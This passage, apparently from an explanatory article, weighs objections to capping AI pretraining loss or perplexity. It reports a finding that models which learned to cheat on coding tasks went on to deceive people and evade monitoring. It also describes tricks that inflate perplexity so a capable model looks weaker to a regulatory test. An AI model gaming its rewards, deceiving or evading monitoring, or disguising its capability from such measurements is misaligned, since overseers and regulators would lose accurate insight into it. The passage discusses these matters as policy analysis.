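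That shift is part of Kaplan's objection. Lorica summarizes it as an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. 极客慢生活 recalls Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that most needs supervision. Supporters can answer that a limit on loss could be combined with limits on other measurements, as Pachocki suggests.

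Perplexity would also be easy to game without strict rules. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A less obvious trick would be to take half the probability the model gives each token and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would raise the log-perplexity by up to 0.69, enough to make a model at 0.76 look far worse than GPT-3.5, without changing how it ranks the possible next tokens.
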